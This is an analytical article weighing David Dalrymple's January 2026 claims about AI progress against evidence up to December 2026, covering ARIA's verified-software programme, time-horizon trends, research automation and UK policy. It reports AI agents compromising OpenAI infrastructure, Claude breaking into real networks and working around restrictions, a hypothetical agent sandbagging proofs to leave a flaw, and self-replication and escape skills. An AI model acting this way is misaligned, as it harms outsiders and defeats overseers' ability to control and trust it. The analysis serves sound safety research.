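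No proof about the firewall can help against tricking the engineer, because the firewall has to forward a permitted command from the permitted machine. The company would need other defences, such as a second person's approval for dangerous commands or limits built into the pumps.

Defenders can use a list of assumptions to decide where to look. Klein and colleagues compare verification to a lens that focuses testing and review on critical unverified code. ARIA's red team can likewise ignore the code that the proofs cover and attack the compiler, the hardware and the specification.

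### The first eight projects

By October 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, more than its planned maximum of six blue teams and one red team. ARIA says their targets range from the containment of AI agents to the code on millions of Android devices. Eight blue teams at the lowest planned amount would use the whole £20 million, leaving nothing for a red team, so the awards are probably small unless the red team is one of the eight projects.

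The £20 million is more than earlier plans would have left for this work. If ARIA had spent £41 million on tools and £5.4 million on the first applications, only £12.6 million of the programme's £59 million would have remained. ARIA still gives the total as £59 million, so it has probably spent less on tools than it once planned.

ARIA had reported no results from these projects. Projects that started on 1 September would have finished their first sprint in late October and would not have faced the red team a second time until the second week of December. Until then, even a team with a perfect record would have withstood only one week of attack, on its first and easiest target.

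The call remains open to new blue teams. ARIA reviews applications every quarter, though it may make no awards in a given round. Innovate UK Business Connect gave 31 October 2026 as the next deadline.

Private investors have begun to back similar work. In November, *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent* (Dina, 2026) reported that the London start-up Sequent had raised $2.2 million for Alan, an AI tool that searches for proofs that software obeys its safety rules. That is less than ARIA offers a single blue team, which suggests that a market for verified software exists but is still small, and that public money can make a difference at this stage.

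### An AI that does not try

Ammann's thesis ends with questions ARIA has not settled. The most important is still how far the plan depends on AI that people can steer. ARIA intends to keep monitoring whether alignment methods work as models become more capable.

The checker protects well against an AI that lies about a proof, but not against one that deliberately doesn't attempt it. Suppose an agent has to verify 100 functions and wants to leave one of them open to attack. It proves the other 99 and reports that the last is too difficult. If the deadline is close, the team may ship that function with only ordinary tests. People could not easily tell the agent's refusal from honest failure, since some functions really are too difficult. Having a second model try the same function would help, unless both models have the same aim.

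Red-teaming has a similar weakness. ARIA requires the red and blue teams to be independent, but independent organisations can still rely on the same AI model. If that model tends to overlook a certain type of flaw, or does so deliberately, it may leave the flaw in when building a system and fail to report it when attacking one. Having the two teams use models from different companies would be an easy precaution.

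These problems don't make the plan worse than the usual alternative of running AI-written code after some tests and a quick review, since an uncooperative AI can hide a flaw in that code more easily. The main danger is that people will trust a product more because most of it comes with proofs, and stop looking closely at the parts without them.

ARIA also does not know how quickly the method will spread from software to machines and infrastructure, or who will maintain the tools when the programme ends in 2027. It expects the most important applications to come from other people after that. Those people will need someone to fix bugs in the database, adapt it to new AI models and keep old proofs valid as the software changes. In May 2026 ARIA was still working out how to replace the maintainer it had lost along with the machine-learning phase.

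## The interview's claims against the evidence up to December 2026

By December 2026, researchers, companies and the UK government had published enough evidence to test several of Dalrymple's January claims. The evidence supports his claims about the speed of AI progress and the unreliability of AI systems, but only partly supports those about automated research and what governments understand. His forecast about most economically valuable work has just over four years left.

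### How fast AI is improving

Dalrymple was right that AI was improving fast, and the eight-month doubling estimate that newspapers printed beside his warning soon proved too slow. The figure came from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in which the AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised two years of tests on more than 30 frontier systems. In December 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. On apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience, models succeeded 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

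For the success rates, AISI usually ran each model ten times on every task in a fixed set and counted the successes. This score is easy to understand, but it can't show further progress once models solve every task. For the eight-month figure, AISI instead used the time horizon, a method it took from METR.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. If a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of five-hour tasks, its 80% time horizon is one hour and its 50% time horizon is five hours. These are the times a skilled person would need, and the agent is typically several times faster.

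When The Guardian published the interview, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes at a 50% success rate, which METR's David Rein discussed that week on the podcast AXRP, in episode *47* (2026). On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest measurements, which include much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These two figures are consistent with the earlier record, since three doublings at that rate take just under 11 months and turn 4 hours 50 minutes into about 39 hours.

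AISI's estimate changed too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months, which the institute had calculated internally by February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than even that trend predicted. For comparison, METR (2026) put the doubling time for software tasks from 2019 to 2025 at about seven months. Over a year, the differences between these rates are large:

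| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks, 2019 to 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times | METR |
| Cybersecurity tasks, as of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times | AISI |
| Cybersecurity tasks, as of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times | AISI |
| METR's tasks, as of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | Faisal |

The growth rates are more trustworthy than the horizons. The LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler repeated METR's analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

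Long tasks cause much of this uncertainty because it is expensive to time people doing them. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. AISI has six tasks that long, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI cannot tell how much longer a task the model could have completed. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task so that it can estimate a horizon at all. This keeps models comparable but understates what the newest ones can do.

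Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take them two minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons so overstate some of the earlier progress, but this does not explain the growth during 2026, which started from nearly five hours.

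Some professional forecasters expected less. On 14 January, ten days after the interview, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, and gave a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast far too cautious, as she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Cotra, who had since joined METR, now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The November figure of about a working week is well above her first forecast and well below her second.

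### A day of research work

The evidence partly supports Dalrymple's forecast that AI would automate a day of research work by late 2026. Whether the forecast was right depends on what counts as a day's work and how often AI has to succeed.

In February, Claude Opus 4.6 passed the easiest version of the test, which counts a day's work as a single well-defined software task that takes a person eight hours and requires AI to succeed only half the time. But METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a result that a computer can check. METR compares them to work for a new employee or a freelancer who has never seen the project. It warns that succeeding at eight-hour tasks does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's job.

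Data from inside an AI company are closer to what most people would call research work. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction matters when comparing this with Dalrymple's prediction, which it otherwise seems to exceed. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

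In November, OpenAI published a second report called *Research acceleration* (2026), on work its agents did unaided. In October the agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

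Each of these tasks takes at most half a working day. Suppose a day's research consists of three of them, each depending on the one before. At a 46% success rate per task, agents would complete all three about 10% of the time. They would do so 49% of the time if every task were as easy for them as watching training runs, and less than 2% of the time if every task were inference code. The real figures may be higher because an agent can retry a failed task, but somebody has to notice the failure first.

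Success in research is also hard to define. For its September figures, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out uncertain cases. This is reasonable for a program that either runs or doesn't, but less so for an experiment, because a person may need weeks to find out whether the result means anything.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees. Hong and colleagues do not conclude that the job is 65% automated. Every output would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it, and the models may have met the easier criteria first. For example, they proposed promising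 research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments somebody could run.

A month later, Epoch tested newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard. Getting from 82% to 100% can account for most of an employer's cost, because a person still has to check everything to find the errors.

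METR found a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models largely on coding and mathematics problems that a computer can mark, and nobody has an automatic way to judge whether a research idea is good.

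Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the strongest sceptical case from these data. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 33 times those that OpenAI's agents manage inside the company, and 41 times those at Google. He also finds that the gap is growing. Part of the gap comes from the extrapolation, which estimates horizons from models' scores on other tests. It may also arise because researchers give agents vaguer instructions than METR does and use simple scripts for the easy tasks. But Naam is right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of real research that a company can hand over to agents.

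Dalrymple's forecast was therefore accurate for well-defined tasks that AI completes about half the time, but too early for the full range of a researcher's daily work. At OpenAI, people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Planning was only a tiny part of what its agents did.

### Research that speeds up research

METR produced the first detailed outside evidence of the loop in which AI helps to build better AI, after Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would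 stop the pace from rising further.

If AI accounts for just over half of a doubling, it has raised the pace by a little more than 50%. That is already more than some specialists expected for the year. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

Readers cannot check most of this and have to rely on METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

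The loop also does not have to accelerate without limit. OpenAI points out that as agents take over some tasks, the ones they cannot do take up more of researchers' time and limit the overall pace. If coding takes half of a project's time and deciding what to try takes the other half, making coding instant would only double the project's speed. The weaknesses that METR and Epoch found are in the kind of work that would remain. The evidence so far supports the first part of the argument, that AI speeds up AI research, but leaves open whether the loop will move faster than regulators and safety researchers.

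### Self-replication

Losing control of AI would be much more serious if it could copy itself to other computers without permission. In AISI's tests of the skills this requires, models' success rate rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. But Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AISI considered models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The models had trouble getting and keeping access to new computing resources. AISI also had no evidence that any model had tried to copy itself of its own accord.

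Both findings can be true, because the tests are simplified and a real escape needs many things to go right. If an escape took five steps and a model managed each one 60% of the time, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time. A model can therefore score well on separate skills and still usually fail to escape, though if somebody ran thousands of attempts, some would probably succeed.

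The obstacle that AISI described has probably become smaller since then, because an AI can gain access to computers by breaking into them. In AISI's 2026 tests, a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and another that no model had completed before in 3 of 10. The networks were small and undefended, and the AI started with a foothold inside. These results do not establish that a model could keep control of other people's computers for long, let alone that it would try to. Self-replication in the real world remains an open question, though the December 2025 findings are now less reassuring.

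### Errors and aims

Events in 2026 bear out Dalrymple's statement that people "can't assume these systems are reliable". Some of the errors were ordinary. When Epoch had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment, it set a text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A careful reader could catch that mistake, but a company that had also automated the reading would have acted on it.

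Other errors affected real computer systems. In July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down part of its training system and brought it back with much stricter limits.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, examined four cases in which Claude had broken into outside organisations' computers during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake gave the models access to the real internet. The models came across signs that the targets were real but gave them too little weight. In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* added cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. One model sent a false tip to a police site about unsolved murders. In most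 of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal.

These reports are clear evidence that the models are unreliable, and the failures affected outsiders, whom competition protects least. The reports are much weaker evidence about the models' goals. A model that mistakes a real computer for part of a simulation may break into it without aiming to harm anyone. Getting round a restriction is harder to excuse, because the model has detected the restriction and continued anyway. Anthropic called the behaviour in the break-ins misaligned. That is fair if it means the models put too much weight on finishing the task, but this is far short of planning to deceive people or take power.

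The incidents also don't show that the models mean well. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four break-ins, but a model that believes it is doing a permitted exercise has no reason to conceal anything. In July, Dalrymple said Claude was ruthless in a business simulation because it had learned to treat tests as games. That could also explain the break-ins, but it is a poorer explanation for what Claude did during Anthropic's ordinary internal work, which was not a test.

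Before the interview, AISI had looked at whether models deceive testers by deliberately underperforming. It found that they can sometimes do so when asked, but it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. This is mildly reassuring, but it is still a reason to be careful with test results, because a model that hid its abilities well would leave no evidence.

### Commercial pressure and control

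Dalrymple's claim that economic pressure would make the science of reliability come too late is still open, because he did not say when the science would be needed. In September, OpenAI wrote, "We cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace," which is nearly what Dalrymple had told The Guardian eight months earlier.

OpenAI's behaviour last summer is mixed evidence for Dalrymple's view of commercial pressure. After its agents' misconduct, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It did so even though no competitor had to pause, so commercial pressure did not prevent a costly precaution. But the pause was short, and some other research continued.

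On 7 August, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and required researchers to use it only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased use for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A safety rule that covers one model may therefore slow work on that model but hardly slow the company, because researchers can use the computing power for other models.

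Dalrymple also said that people might be able to control and mitigate the harm in time. AISI's tests of safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, give this some support. For certain requests, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past one model's safeguards as those of a model released six months earlier. Yet AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested. Greater effort deters casual criminals more than determined ones, who need to succeed only once and can share the method.

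These safeguards also do nothing about a model that anyone can download and modify. AISI, citing outside data, put the gap between such models and the best closed ones at four to eight months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an eight-month gap is more than two doublings, so defenders with early access to the best models have an advantage. But it lasts only those few months, and a hospital or water company may take longer than that to replace its software. The evidence up to December 2026 does not settle the interview's claim about control.

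### What governments understand

Dalrymple's claim that the public sector understood coming breakthroughs less well than AI companies did is partly right, but it was never true of the whole public sector. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, and by February 2026 it had nearly halved its estimate of the doubling time. Its warnings have also become more urgent. Alongside its newer figures, it described a "critical window to build resilience" and told organisations to invest in basic security now.

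Ministers were saying much the same by the autumn. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech on 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), spoke of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence" and called for machines that leave humans in charge. He said the prime minister had given him a seat at the cabinet table because the government took the risks of AI seriously. The speech is strong evidence that British ministers had heard of the danger Dalrymple described.

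Awareness had led to fewer decisions than the speech might suggest. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists the measures that the government announced that day. The most concrete was an extension of two pilots in which frontier AI had helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems. AISI was also testing the latest generation of models. The rest was at an earlier stage:

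- The government would "explore" changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including AI that evades human oversight.
- It would look at how organisations could report near misses as well as serious incidents.
- AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to an incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies that governments normally plan for.
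- The government promised details of its support for AI verification, which checks developers' claims about their systems, in the coming months.

Near-miss reporting may be the most useful of these. Airlines learn a lot from accidents that almost happened, and several of the summer's AI incidents did little damage but exposed serious weaknesses. A government that hears about such incidents only when a company chooses to report them publicly will learn more slowly than the company does.

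Dalrymple's claim holds up best on that difference in information. METR could see Anthropic's data but could not publish most of what mattered. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that companies have stronger models in-house than the public ones, and that the acceleration in AI progress is visible only if those in-house models are counted. Mowshowitz also wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report, which would be unnecessary if legislators already had it. AISI works with developers and has tested some models before release, so it presumably knows more than it can publish, but a minister explaining a new law to Parliament needs evidence that Parliament can see.

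### Most economically valuable work by 2031

Until January 2031, nobody can judge Dalrymple's projection that machines might do most economically valuable tasks better and more cheaply than people, but the changes it would require by then can be identified.

METR gives several reasons why long time horizons do not mean that AI can do most jobs. Its tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons in other fields to differ greatly. Most jobs also involve working with other people and producing results that a computer cannot score. METR found that AI performed substantially worse when people judged its work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it.

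Cost is the other. In August, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Udinmwen reported in November that some researchers were using up to $23,000. At $7,000 a day, a year of 250 working days would cost $1.75 million. OpenAI pays less than its customers do, and its researchers often run several agents at once, so the spending covers more than one person's work. Prices for a given level of ability may also fall a long way in four years. But employers in most fields could not afford to use AI as these researchers do.

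Change may come suddenly in each type of work, because even an AI that meets 90% of an employer's standard needs a person to correct it until it meets all of it. Epoch has already dropped making basic charts from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one at the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. Before the test existed, Epoch's Anson Ho tried to hand his own job over to AI. It failed every task he gave it, but he forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade, which is also when Dalrymple's five years end.
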